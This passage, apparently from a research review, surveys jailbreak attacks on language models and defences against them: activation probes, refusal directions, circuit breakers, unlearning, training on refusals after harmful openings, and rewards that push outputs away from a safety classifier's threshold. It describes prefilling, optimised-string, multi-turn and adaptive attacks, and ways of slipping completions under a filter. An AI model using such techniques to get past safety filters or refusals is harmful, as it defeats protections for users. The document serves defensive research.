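A probe trained only on attack A does worse. Successful attempts with A have a low first number and a high second number, so the training data don't show which of the two matters. If the probe gives them equal weight, it will classify every attempt with A correctly but wrongly predict failure for attempts with B at between one third and two thirds of full strength. If it relies on the second number alone, it will miss every success with B.

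In this example, the attacks share a boundary but cross it in different places. Real models may be messier, and the two teams tested only one model in common, Llama 3.2 3B. Steering with jailbreak vectors worked less well on it than on any other model tested, with 14% of jailbreaks still succeeding, and probes on it averaged 55 to 64% on held-out methods.

A shared boundary would support the prediction claim but not establish it, because an attack could still move some requests much further than others. The jailbreak vectors are averages over hundreds of requests, which hides this variation. Neither team compared each plain request's margin with whether a jailbreak later worked on it.

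### Whether successful jailbreaks lie near the boundary

Even if jailbreaks cross a shared boundary, they may end up well beyond it. But adding a random steering vector reversed between 15% and 43% of the successful jailbreaks, depending on the model, which suggests that some had only just succeeded. Random steering also produced replies that no longer addressed the question, however, so some of these reversals may reflect noise.

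In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) measured where the prompts of one jailbreak family lie in relation to ordinary prompts. They re-examined JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from activations, and proposed a different detector based on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had found such a direction in 13 chat models. For each prompt to Llama 3 8B, Derya and Sunar calculated the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gave 15 numbers per prompt.

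They then calculated each prompt's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual it would be as a member of a group:

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

The list f contains the prompt's 15 numbers, and μ contains the group's averages. The matrix Σ records how much each number varies within the group and how the numbers vary together. For a single number, d is how many standard deviations the prompt is from the average. If two numbers vary independently and the prompt is three standard deviations from the average on one and four on the other, d is 5. If two numbers usually rise together, a prompt with one high and one low has a larger d than either number would give alone.

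For each prompt, Derya and Sunar calculated the distance to a group of ordinary harmless prompts and to a group of ordinary harmful ones, and kept the smaller value. The median was 2.7 for both new harmless and new harmful prompts, but 7.1 for 164 prompts from one jailbreak family. Even ordinary prompts are some distance from the average because the distance accumulates over 15 numbers. If the numbers were independent, a prompt 0.7 standard deviations from the average on every number would have a distance of 2.7, and one about 1.8 standard deviations away on every number would have a distance of 7.1.

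These jailbreak prompts therefore resemble neither group, but they may still be close to the safety boundary. Their average similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero, while harmful prompts had clearly negative values and most harmless prompts had mildly positive ones. Suppose harmless prompts average +0.2 and harmful ones −0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. A prompt at zero is then 6.7 standard deviations from each average, yet halfway between them. A model could switch from refusal to compliance near that halfway point, but this isn't guaranteed.

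This family is also a poor guide to jailbreaks in general, because its designers adapted it to JBShield. Derya and Sunar tried their detector on 50 prompts from each of nine other families, with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. It flagged every prompt in five families, including encoded requests and translations into Zulu, but only 58% in a family whose prompts a language model had refined to sound natural.

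The long distances may partly reflect unfamiliar language rather than refusal. A harmless question in Zulu might also look unusual next to English prompts. Defences such as Activation Boundary Defense, which try to keep activations within a safe region, need to distinguish such questions from jailbreaks.

### Physically dangerous instructions

The discussion so far has treated harmfulness as roughly one direction. If the model represents different dangers in different ways, it may have several boundaries, and a request could be close to one and far from another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, using instructions to household robots. Some are openly destructive, such as setting fire to a curtain. Others sound innocent but are dangerous, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. The paper calls these "textual" and "physical" jailbreaks,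 although they are plain instructions that make no attempt to get around safety training. The experiment therefore compares kinds of danger more than kinds of attack.

The researchers took 300 safe instructions, 113 involving textual danger and 187 involving physical danger, and computed a separate direction for each kind of danger. On Qwen2.5-3B, a classifier using only the textual direction misclassified 163 of the 600 instructions, and one using only the physical direction misclassified 159. A classifier using both misclassified 148, only 11 fewer than the physical direction alone.

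Two other results from the paper make this gain look even less important. A probe with access to all the activations was 86.2% accurate (about 83 errors), so much of the useful information lay outside both directions. A simple classifier that used only the words in each instruction, and nothing from the model, was 79.8% accurate (about 121 errors), which was better than the combined directions.

Wang and colleagues also measured the angle between the weights of a textual probe and those of a physical probe. It was 76°, but when they split the dangerous instructions at random and trained a probe on each part, the average angle was already 60°. The 16° difference is statistically significant on this model, though the researchers didn't finish the comparison on the larger ones. They also used a list of 25 keywords to separate the textual cases from the physical ones, so some of the difference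 may come from vocabulary.

The signals for textual and physical danger appear to overlap considerably. Across four Qwen models, a probe trained on physical cases caught 68 to 85% of textual ones, though a probe trained on textual cases caught only 20 to 33% of physical ones.

The paper has better evidence that activations contain some information about physical danger. In a separate set of instructions, the researchers balanced the wording so that only the combination of an object and a place made an instruction dangerous, and counting words did not help identify the dangerous ones. On combinations it hadn't seen, a probe ranked a dangerous instruction above a safe one 72% of the time, compared with 40% for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels. This supports using activations to detect such dangers, but it doesn't test whether textual and physical dangers have separate boundaries.

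### The boundary from one layer to the next

All these measurements depend on the layer researchers choose. Ball and colleagues found that steering worked well in the middle layers of Qwen1.5 14B and much less well in early or late ones. Wang and colleagues picked the layer where their probe was most accurate: layer 27 of 36 in the smallest Qwen model they tested and layer 26 of 48 in another. In the jailbreak family that Derya and Sunar studied, prompts lay between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 but had moved towards the harmful group by layer 32.

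*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most informative layers vary between models and even between prompts to the same model. The researchers compared each test prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, they ranked the reference prompts by how close their activations were to those of the test prompt, then checked whether the closest one was harmless.

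With one type of jailbreak, the prompts were closer to harmful examples in roughly layers 16 to 20, then drifted towards harmless ones after about layer 22. Some switched back and forth. On this measure, a single jailbreak can cross between the two groups several times. But Zhang and colleagues did not show that each crossing affected the model's reply, so being close to harmless prompts may not mean that a jailbreak gets the model to comply.

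Probes also do poorly when only the layer changes, which is another reason not to read too much into their failures on new attacks. Kirch and colleagues trained a probe on one layer and tested it on the others, using the same attacks. Its average accuracy was only 54 to 68%, depending on the model and the type of probe, which for most of the models is similar to the accuracy on held-out attacks. A probe can evidently fail because the model represents the same information differently, even when the jailbreak works the same way.

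When margins are measured from activations, the prediction depends on the layer used. A request might be close to the boundary at layer 18 and far from it at layer 25. Researchers who choose the layer that best separates successes from failures will probably overestimate how well it predicts the next attack, unless they test it on attacks they didn't use to choose it.

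## Whether training on borderline failures protects against new attacks

If different jailbreaks work partly by causing the same internal change in a model, training that blocks the change under one jailbreak might also block it under others. The repair claim is that training on failures near the boundary can do this. Several methods have sharply reduced the success of attacks missing from their training data. But most of them use blatantly harmful text or large random samples of jailbreaks, and their developers didn't measure how close each example was to the model's boundary. These results are therefore stronger evidence that repairs can generalise than that developers should choose borderline failures to train on.

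### Many jailbreaks and their harmless lookalikes

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics in logs of real chatbot conversations. Language models then combined two to seven of these at random to turn plain harmful requests into jailbreaks. The resulting training set also contains the plain requests and two kinds of harmless prompt, one resembling harmful requests and the other resembling jailbreaks. A model trained on this set learns to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones.

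The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 safety examples (50,000 of each kind), and compared it with a model fine-tuned only on the general examples. The safety data cut the attack success rate from 59.1% to 3.1% on plain harmful requests, and from 71.0% to 1.7% on new jailbreaks built from the same tactics. It cut the success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of human-written templates from another source, from 66.0% to 14.0%. These prompts are a fairer test of whether the training protects against new attacks, but even they weren't fully held out, because people in the chat logs had probably used similar templates.

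The model became only slightly less useful. Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks rose from 0.8% to 1.6%, and the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

Surprisingly, training a model to answer the harmless lookalikes also made it refuse more attacks. A model trained on jailbreaks without the lookalikes refused 54.8% of harmless prompts in the same style, yet the "Do Anything Now" templates still worked 44.3% of the time. With the lookalikes, it refused 2.8% of the harmless prompts, and the templates worked 16.0% of the time. Perhaps a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks learns to refuse their style, while one also trained on harmless prompts in that style has to learn what makes a request harmful.

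This result gives some support to the repair claim, since lookalikes are worded much like harmful prompts, though a written policy would plainly allow many of them. However, if each version of the training set had 50,000 examples of each kind it included, the version with lookalikes also had twice as much safety data.

Training against a single kind of attack generalises much less. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested R2D2, a Mistral 7B model trained against strings found by a search algorithm, much like those in the Purple Problem. Such strings succeeded 7.8% of the time on R2D2 and 88.7% on an ordinary Mistral chat model. But attacks in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded 59.9% of the time on R2D2 and 69.5% on the ordinary model. R2D2 also scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared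 with 7.6 for the ordinary model. The two models were also trained differently in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but R2D2 was clearly much better protected against the attack it had trained on.

### Training on harmful completions

Jailbreak prompts vary widely, but the harmful completions they elicit are often alike, so Zou and colleagues trained on the completions. Their method, circuit breaking, disrupts the activations a model produces while writing harmful text.

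They keep a frozen copy of the original model and feed the same harmful completion to the copy and the model being trained. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, or zero if the similarity is negative. Training therefore turns the model's activations until they are perpendicular to those that used to produce the harmful text. A second loss, applied to harmless text, penalises any distance between the two models' activations. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

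Llama 3 would refuse the harmful requests, so the researchers deleted them and trained on the completions alone. They did not use the requests' margins to select this data.

The average success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. None of the attacks was in the training data, though the researchers used some fixed attack prompts to choose the training settings. Scores on the conversation test fell by less than 1%. When the researchers trained a separate version on each of six categories of harm, protection depended largely on how similar the training category was to the one tested. Training on broad categories generalised better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

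Later tests were less favourable. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, strengthened an attack that directly alters the numbers representing the input, raising its success rate to 100% from the 15.7% and 9.6% that Zou and colleagues had reported for their version. This shows that the harmful behaviour was still available inside the model, but not that ordinary prompts would work as well, since users of a hosted chatbot can't alter those numbers.

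Circuit breakers also seem to increase over-refusal more near the boundary. Zou and colleagues found that refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tested circuit breakers on harmless questions chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Refusals rose from 7.4% to 49.0% on Llama 3 and from 1.7% to 83.3% on Mistral. Much of the protection in that test may have come from over-refusal.

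### The ripple effect

Unlearning is training that makes particular text less probable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, used it to test how far a small amount of safety training generalizes. Their data had 100 harmful questions, each with a harmful completion and a refusal, and 1,000 harmless conversations, but no jailbreaks. Their version of unlearning lowers the probability of the harmful completion and raises that of the refusal. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the refusals alone.

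The table gives results on 100 different questions, except for the last row, which covers 250 harmless requests that look harmful. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

| Test | Mistral: no safety data | Mistral: refusals | Mistral: unlearning | Llama 3.1: no safety data | Llama 3.1: refusals | Llama 3.1: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 67% | 34% | 1% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
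| Human-written jailbreaks | 74.2% | 27.3% | 1.7% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| Optimised strings | 87% | 84% | 5% | 73% | 68% | 4% |
| Rewriting by another model | 73% | 65% | 26% | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| Prefilling | 92% | 85% | 0% | 87% | 88% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 29.6% |

(The models without safety data had received extra training on harmless conversations, which can itself weaken refusals.)

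We can roughly estimate r and c from these results using the log-odds argument, where r is the improvement on plain requests and c is the part of it that an attack cancels. If we treat the share of questions answered as a probability, training on refusals lowered Mistral's score by 1.4 on plain requests but by only 0.2 under optimised strings, so the attack cancelled about four-fifths of the improvement. With unlearning, r was about 5.3, and c was only 0.5 for optimised strings but 3.3 when another model rewrote the request. These figures are imprecise because one percentage point is a single question.

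Zhang and colleagues call this spread to unseen questions the ripple effect. They found that jailbreaks greatly change a request's activations, but the activations for harmful completions cluster whatever the question. Harmful completions also share phrases and steps. On Llama 3.1, the typical probability of each token in a harmful completion to an unseen question fell by a factor of about 340,000.

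This is good evidence that a small repair can protect against unfamiliar jailbreaks. But the training examples paired blatantly harmful requests with completions from an uncensored model, and nobody had selected them for being borderline.

The effect was weakest where the policy boundary is unclear. Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired Llama model on 240 questions from 16 risk categories. Many of the failures involved subtle bias or requests whose harmfulness depends on context, such as building a chemical sprayer. Others involved requests for persuasive misinformation, probably because it can be written in many ways and has no fixed set of steps for the model to unlearn.

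Their experiments with direct preference optimisation show that results depend heavily on the training method. They trained Llama on the same 100 questions with two values of a setting that controls how far training separates the refusal from the harmful completion. With the smaller separation, optimised strings succeeded on 34% of unseen questions and the model refused 8.8% of harmless lookalikes. With the larger one, the strings succeeded on 2% and the model refused 35.6% of the lookalikes. Comparisons of training sets therefore need to keep such settings fixed.

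### Training at the moment of crossing

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on refusals did almost nothing to protect against prefilling. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) had already described the likely reason. Safety training changes the first few tokens of a response most, and once a model is past them, it may continue much as it would have without the training.

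Suppose a model starts a harmful reply 1% of the time and, once started, finishes it 90% of the time. If training reduces the 1% to 0.01%, the model looks a hundred times safer on plain requests, but an attacker who supplies the harmful opening still succeeds 90% of the time. In effect, the model has two safety margins, one before the reply begins and one after a harmful opening.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, train on both. They argue that direct preference optimisation stops too early, because its training signal weakens as the gap in log-probability between the refusal and the harmful completion widens. The signal is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(βC)), where C is how much training has widened the gap and β is a setting. With β = 0.5 and C = 10, the signal is about 1% of its starting strength. Training can widen the gap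 this much just by making the harmful completion less likely, without making the model more likely to refuse.

Their method, dual-objective optimisation, starts with a harmful request x, a refusal s and a harmful completion h. It then applies two losses.

1. The researchers choose a random number k and place the first k tokens of h after the request. The model must now refuse, and its loss is −ln π(s | x, h₁…h_k), where π is the probability that the model gives to the refusal at that point.
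2. The other loss lowers the probability of the whole harmful completion after the plain request. It is −(2/β) ln sigmoid(−β ln[π(h | x)/π₀(h | x)]), where π₀ is the probability under the original model.

The loss on refusals stays equally strong however unlikely the harmful completion becomes, so it doesn't stop early. The loss on harmful text weakens as the completion becomes rarer. With β = 0.5, it keeps about 1% of its strength once the completion is 22,000 times rarer than before. Pushing the probability down without this weakening damages the model. The researchers also give 80% of the total weight to ordinary training on harmless examples.

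Because the reply opens with harmful text, the model is trained at the point where it crosses the safety boundary. In an ordinary refusal example, the model may already be nearly certain to refuse, so it has little left to learn. After a harmful opening, it probably tends to continue, and the training teaches it to switch to refusing. Varying k teaches this at different points in the reply.

Still, this only approximately tests the repair claim, because neither loss singles out borderline requests. The researchers pick k at random, without checking where the model would switch from refusal to compliance. The loss on harmful text also starts equally strong for every completion, whether the model would have produced it once in ten attempts or once in a million.

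One version of the method gives more weight to tokens that are likelier under a safety-trained model than under the original model, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. A token's weight doubles if the safety-trained model makes it 32 times likelier.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. "Refusals after harmful openings" is Qi and colleagues' method, which uses only the loss on refusals.

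| Training | Prefilling | Optimised strings | Evolved prompts | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| Dual-objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| Weighted dual-objective | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

The training imitates prefilling, so that attack was not held out. The optimised strings were absent from training, but Zhao and colleagues point out that they also work by getting the model to begin a compliant reply. The multi-turn attack, which approaches a harmful request gradually over a conversation, is the least similar to the training. The weighted method reduced its success by only a seventh, though on a smaller Gemma model it reduced it from 55.4% to 34.7%. Protection therefore seems to extend mostly to attacks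 that cross the boundary in a similar place.

Circuit breakers did better than the dual-objective method on every attack except prefilling. Their developers trained them on whole harmful completions, without teaching the model to refuse at any particular point. This counts somewhat against the view that training at the point where a model crosses its safety boundary gives the broadest protection, although the models also differed in their training data. Prefilling attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 33.8% of the time, about ten times the rate Zou and colleagues reported using a different set of requests and a different judge.

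The dual-objective method lowered accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning only slightly, from 57.7% to 56.5%, or to 57.3% with the weighted version. The weighted version raised refusals on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 40.9% to 44.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some openings cut off after k tokens are still harmless, so the model learns to refuse after innocent words.

Later work supports training beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of harmful replies, the staged version reduced the probability of harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly as the ordinary version, on the paper's measure. The paper credits this for the model's better resistance to prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports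 that a model's internal signs of harmfulness become easier to detect as a harmful reply goes on, provided researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn. A model that continues a harmful reply may therefore still have the information it needs to stop.

### Simulating jailbreaks nobody has written

Training on completions doesn't require predicting new prompts. Chen and colleagues instead try to predict the activations that new prompts might produce. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small extra network to steer activations towards refusal.

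They first showed that training on known jailbreaks is not enough. They trained an existing steering defence on Mistral 7B with increasing numbers of attack families, and scored the completions for harmfulness from 0 to 100. For one attack, in which another model refines the request, the score was 62.9 without the defence. It was 38.5 after training on one other family, 37.5 after two and 35.7 after three. It fell to 7.8 when the training included that attack and all the other families. Training on known attacks therefore gave some protection against a held-out one, but adding more families barely increased it.

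The new method alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the researchers search for varied directions to add to the model's activations on harmful requests it refuses. They favour directions that have a large, consistent effect on later layers and produce activations the current defence corrects poorly. In the outer step, they train the defence to correct these activations, with a penalty for changing harmless ones. The training set consists of 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, half of which resemble harmful requests.

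The simulated activations start on the refusing side of the model's boundary, and many cross it. In a preliminary test on Llama 3, 62 of 128 directions produced a successful jailbreak for a typical request. But the method searches for activations that are hard to correct, and these may be far beyond the boundary.

Across six families of real attacks, none of them used in training, the average harmfulness score fell from 59.7 to 5.3 on Mistral and from 14.9 to 4.0 on Llama 3. Refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones rose from 1.7% to 20.7% on Mistral and from 7.4% to 16.6% on Llama 3. Circuit breakers gave similar protection but caused far more over-refusal. This comparison may favor the new method, because its harmless training examples came partly from the same collection as the test questions.

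Chen and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the Mistral model. Without the defence, optimised strings had a harmfulness score of 63.3. With it, the score was 7.1 when the attacker ignored the defence, 12.6 when the search took it into account, and 15.5 when the attacker also looked for activations that the defence would barely move. A defence trained on simulated jailbreaks can thus hold up fairly well against one adaptive method, but the study included no adaptive versions of the other five attack families.

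To explain the results, they measure how well the simulated activations match real jailbreaks. For each attack family, they find the ten directions in which the real activations vary most. The coverage of a simulated activation h is

‖Ph‖²/‖h‖²,

where Ph is the part of h that lies along those ten directions. If h has a length of 5 and Ph has a length of 3, the coverage is 9/25, or 0.36. The score for the family is the average over the 20 simulated activations that match it best.

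Coverage rose during training as harmfulness fell, but it rose much less when the researchers removed the search for hard cases. It also levelled off early for most families when they simulated only activations that made the model start its response with a fixed compliant phrase. This suggests that a method built around one way of crossing the boundary may miss others.

Twenty near-identical activations could score close to 1 on this measure even if they all lay along one of the ten directions and thousands of other activations matched none of them. Coverage and safety could also both improve because training continued. Chen and colleagues say that coverage "is not intended as a formal causal proof", although they call it a decisive driver of performance in their conclusion. A stronger test would hold the amount of training constant and vary only the coverage.

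### Natural rewordings and preference training

A new attack can be an ordinary question. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* that GPT-4 and other safety-trained models can answer natural questions closely related to ones they refuse, even when nobody designed the wording as a jailbreak. The gaps that mismatched generalisation predicts can therefore be very close to the training data.

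Some training methods seem to produce much sturdier refusals than others. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) compared models trained with preference optimisation (reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation) with models trained only to imitate example replies. They searched for attack strings directly on each model and measured how much the strings raised its rate of harmful replies to 25 requests.

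After 100 steps of the search, the increase was zero for two preference-optimised models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B, but at least 40 percentage points for the models trained by imitation. Even after searches of up to 24 hours, the strings found for Llama 2 13B Chat raised its rate by an average of only four percentage points.

One of the vulnerable models had been trained on replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. It gave fewer harmful replies than Starling to plain harmful requests, but learning to refuse those requests had not made it as resistant to jailbreaks as Llama 2 7B Chat.

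Preference optimisation may not be why some models were sturdier, because the developers of several of them had also tested them extensively for weaknesses, and the training data differed. In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the same dataset by both methods, and the two versions were about equally easy to jailbreak. They suggest that the model may have been too small or the data too limited for preference optimisation to work well. The Purple Problem is also evidence against a general rule that preference optimisation protects models, since direct preference optimisation gave almost no protection there to models with about seven billion parameters. How a developer trains a model evidently matters, but these results don't isolate which part of the training makes the difference.

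### The missing control

None of the experiments above compared training on cases near the model's boundary with an equal amount of training on cases far from it. That comparison would require training two copies of one model, one on each kind of case, and testing both against an attack left out of training.

*WildTeaming at Scale* contains the closest substitute for a direct test. It compares two versions of a model, one trained only on plain requests, both harmful and harmless, and the other only on jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them. The "Do Anything Now" templates succeeded 43.7% of the time against the version trained on plain requests and 16.0% against the one trained on jailbreaks. The version trained on jailbreaks did worse on plain harmful requests, which succeeded 20.8% of the time against it and 1.9% against the other.

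The results fit the coverage explanation better than the idea that training near the boundary protects the model, because each kind of training worked best against prompts of its own kind. Jailbreaks and plain requests differ in form but may hardly differ in distance from the boundary. Before the safety training, the model gave harmful replies to 59.1% of plain requests in one test and 71.0% of jailbreaks in another, so both kinds were, on average, quite close to the 50% boundary.

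A proper control would first have to measure how far each request is from the safety boundary. Suppose the near group contains requests that the model answers harmfully 1 to 10% of the time, and the far group contains requests that it answers harmfully less than 0.1% of the time. To place one request in the far group with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 completions without a failure. The far group would supply almost no failures to train on, so an uncensored model could write the harmful completions for both groups, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. This would keep the quality of the text the same in both groups.

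The groups would also need the same mix of topics. Heverin's fragile refusals were concentrated in a few kinds of request, such as ransom notes, so without matching topics, the near group might teach the model mainly about those. Training a third copy on a random selection would test whether choosing examples by distance is worth the effort.

When the researchers compare the two copies, both should refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones equally often. Otherwise, one could score better just by refusing too much. The researchers would also have to run any search-based attack from scratch on each copy, because Kim and colleagues' repair looked perfect until they reran the attack on the repaired model.

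The test would have to be fairly large. If the held-out attack succeeded on 10% of 200 requests against one copy and 15% of another 200 against the other, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 requests for each copy, the same difference would be about 3.4 standard errors.

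## Defences that move outputs away from the boundary

A developer can try to stop a model from producing borderline completions, instead of training it on its borderline failures. Ball and Haupt (2026) propose this in *Don't Walk the Line* for models that run behind a safety classifier. Their boundary is the classifier's threshold, so a completion can be far from it and still be harmful.

### Why avoiding the filter can backfire

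Developers often train the model to trigger this filter less, because users get a refusal instead of an answer whenever the filter wrongly blocks a completion. But if the training rewards a completion just for passing, a completion that scores 0.49 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.01.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the model's answer to a dubious request scores 0.60. Dropping a few alarming words might lower the score to 0.48, and the answer would pass. The training then does not reward any further change, although the answer may be as harmful as before. Harmless answers that scored 0.60 would also end up just under the threshold, where a small change of wording could get them blocked again. If the scores are accurate probabilities of harm, the classifier wrongly passes 48% of the answers that score 0.48, compared with 1% of those that score 0.01.

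The size of this effect depends on the reward. A reward that kept rising as the score fell would keep pushing completions towards a score of zero. Ball and Haupt argue for the effect but do not demonstrate it, because they did not train a model to avoid the filter in any of their experiments.

### Why the threshold is the worst place to be

Ball and Haupt prove that, under certain assumptions, the system is least useful when a completion scores exactly at the threshold. Let t be the classifier's score, where a higher score means the completion is more likely to be unsafe. U₀(t) is the average value to the developer of showing completions with that score, and U₁(t) is the average value of blocking them. The proof assumes that U₀ never rises as t rises, and that U₁ never falls. It also assumes that the developer has put the threshold τ at the best place, where showing and blocking are worth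 the same, so U₀(τ) = U₁(τ). The value of the whole system is then

U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}.

For any score t below τ, the assumptions give

U₁(t) ≤ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≤ U₀(t).

Below the threshold τ, showing the completion is at least as good as blocking it, so U(t) = U₀(t) ≥ U(τ). Above τ, by the same reasoning, blocking is at least as good as showing, so U(t) = U₁(t) ≥ U(τ). The system's value is therefore lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score moves away from it in either direction.

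For example, suppose the score t is the exact probability of harm. Showing a safe completion or blocking a harmful one has a utility of 1, and either mistake has a utility of −1. The expected utility is then U₀(t) = 1 − 2t for showing the completion and U₁(t) = 2t − 1 for blocking it. If the system picks the better action, its expected utility is 0 at a score of 0.5, and 0.9 at either 0.05 or 0.95.

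Moving the threshold doesn't help borderline completions. If the developer in this example set it at 0.3, a completion scoring just below 0.3 would be worth about 0.4, and one scoring exactly 0.3 would be worth −0.4, the lowest value at any score.

But the theorem does not imply that clearly harmful completions are as good as clearly safe ones. If blocking a completion is worth 0 whatever it contains, U(t) is 0 at every score from 0.5 up, so the developer gains nothing when a completion's score rises from 0.55 to 0.95.

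A more serious limitation is that U₀ and U₁ are averages for a fixed model, but training changes the model. If the model learned to write harmful answers that the classifier scored at 0.05, a low score would no longer mean what it did. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may fail if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kinds of harm.

### A reward for clear-cut completions

Their method, Boundary Guidance, trains the model with the reward

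R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a score for usefulness from a separate reward model. The table compares the second term with a reward that depends only on passing the filter.

| Classifier score | What the filter does | Reward for passing | Boundary term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Shows the completion | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | Shows the completion | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | Blocks the completion | 0 | 0.45 |

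Rewriting an answer to lower its score from 0.45 to 0.05 gains 0.40 under Boundary Guidance and nothing under the simpler reward. Boundary Guidance also gives 0.40 for raising the score from 0.45 to 0.95, on the theory that the filter will easily catch a blatantly harmful completion.

The training algorithm has the model write eight completions for each prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight had the same u, the boundary term would favour the blatantly harmful completions as much as the clearly safe ones. Only a difference in u can separate the two, and the reward model scores general quality rather than safety alone.

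A completion that scores 0.95 is far from the classifier's threshold, but the model has already complied with the request. If the classifier fails or a developer removes it, the margin offers no protection.

### What happened in the experiments

Ball and Haupt trained four open models on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks of various types, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 plain harmful questions. The safety classifier was Llama Guard 2 (eight billion parameters). GPT-4.1 rated the system's output for harmfulness, from 0 to 3, and for helpfulness, from 1 to 4. Blocked completions automatically received the least harmful and least helpful scores.

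The table gives averages over all prompt types. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model with the usefulness score u alone.

| Model | Harm: before | Harm: Boundary Guidance | Harm: u alone | Helpfulness: before | Helpfulness: Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness: u alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.76 |
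| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.79 |

Harmfulness fell on every model, and helpfulness changed little on the three larger ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04, but training on usefulness (u) alone lowered it to 0.03. The boundary term made a clear difference to harmfulness only on Gemma, where training on u alone made the model slightly worse. On the smallest model, adding the boundary term gave worse results on both measures than training on u alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run could change the smaller differences.

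The averages obscure a trade-off on plain harmful requests, where Qwen2.5-14B's harmfulness fell from 0.33 to 0.07 but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.89 to 2.56. Some of that loss may be desirable, since a judge can rate a harmful answer as helpful.

The training pushed scores to the extremes. On jailbreak prompts, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's completions that scored between 0.1 and 0.9 fell from 13% to 3%, and average harmfulness fell from 0.28 to 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 3. If only the 13% had changed, their harmfulness would have had to fall by an average of 1.7 points, even though the filter was already blocking those that scored above 0.5. The training therefore probably changed many completions that were already far from the threshold, including harmful ones that the classifier had confidently passed.

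Ball and Haupt also removed u and trained on the boundary term alone. This worked about as well as the full reward on the larger models, but the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Refusing is usually an easy way to score far from the threshold, so the boundary term can't prevent over-refusal by itself.

These results also depended on the judge, the algorithm and the classifier. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, training on the boundary term still reduced harmfulness on all four models, but helpfulness improved only on the largest. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, harmfulness on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, a drop that was not statistically significant. With a smaller, two-billion-parameter classifier, the same model's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but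 its helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

### How much the method relies on the filter

One variant directly tested whether it is safe to encourage blatantly harmful completions. When a separate check classified the prompt as unsafe, the reward rose with the classifier's harm score for the completion. The model therefore learned to answer dangerous prompts more explicitly, and the researchers hoped the filter would catch those answers.

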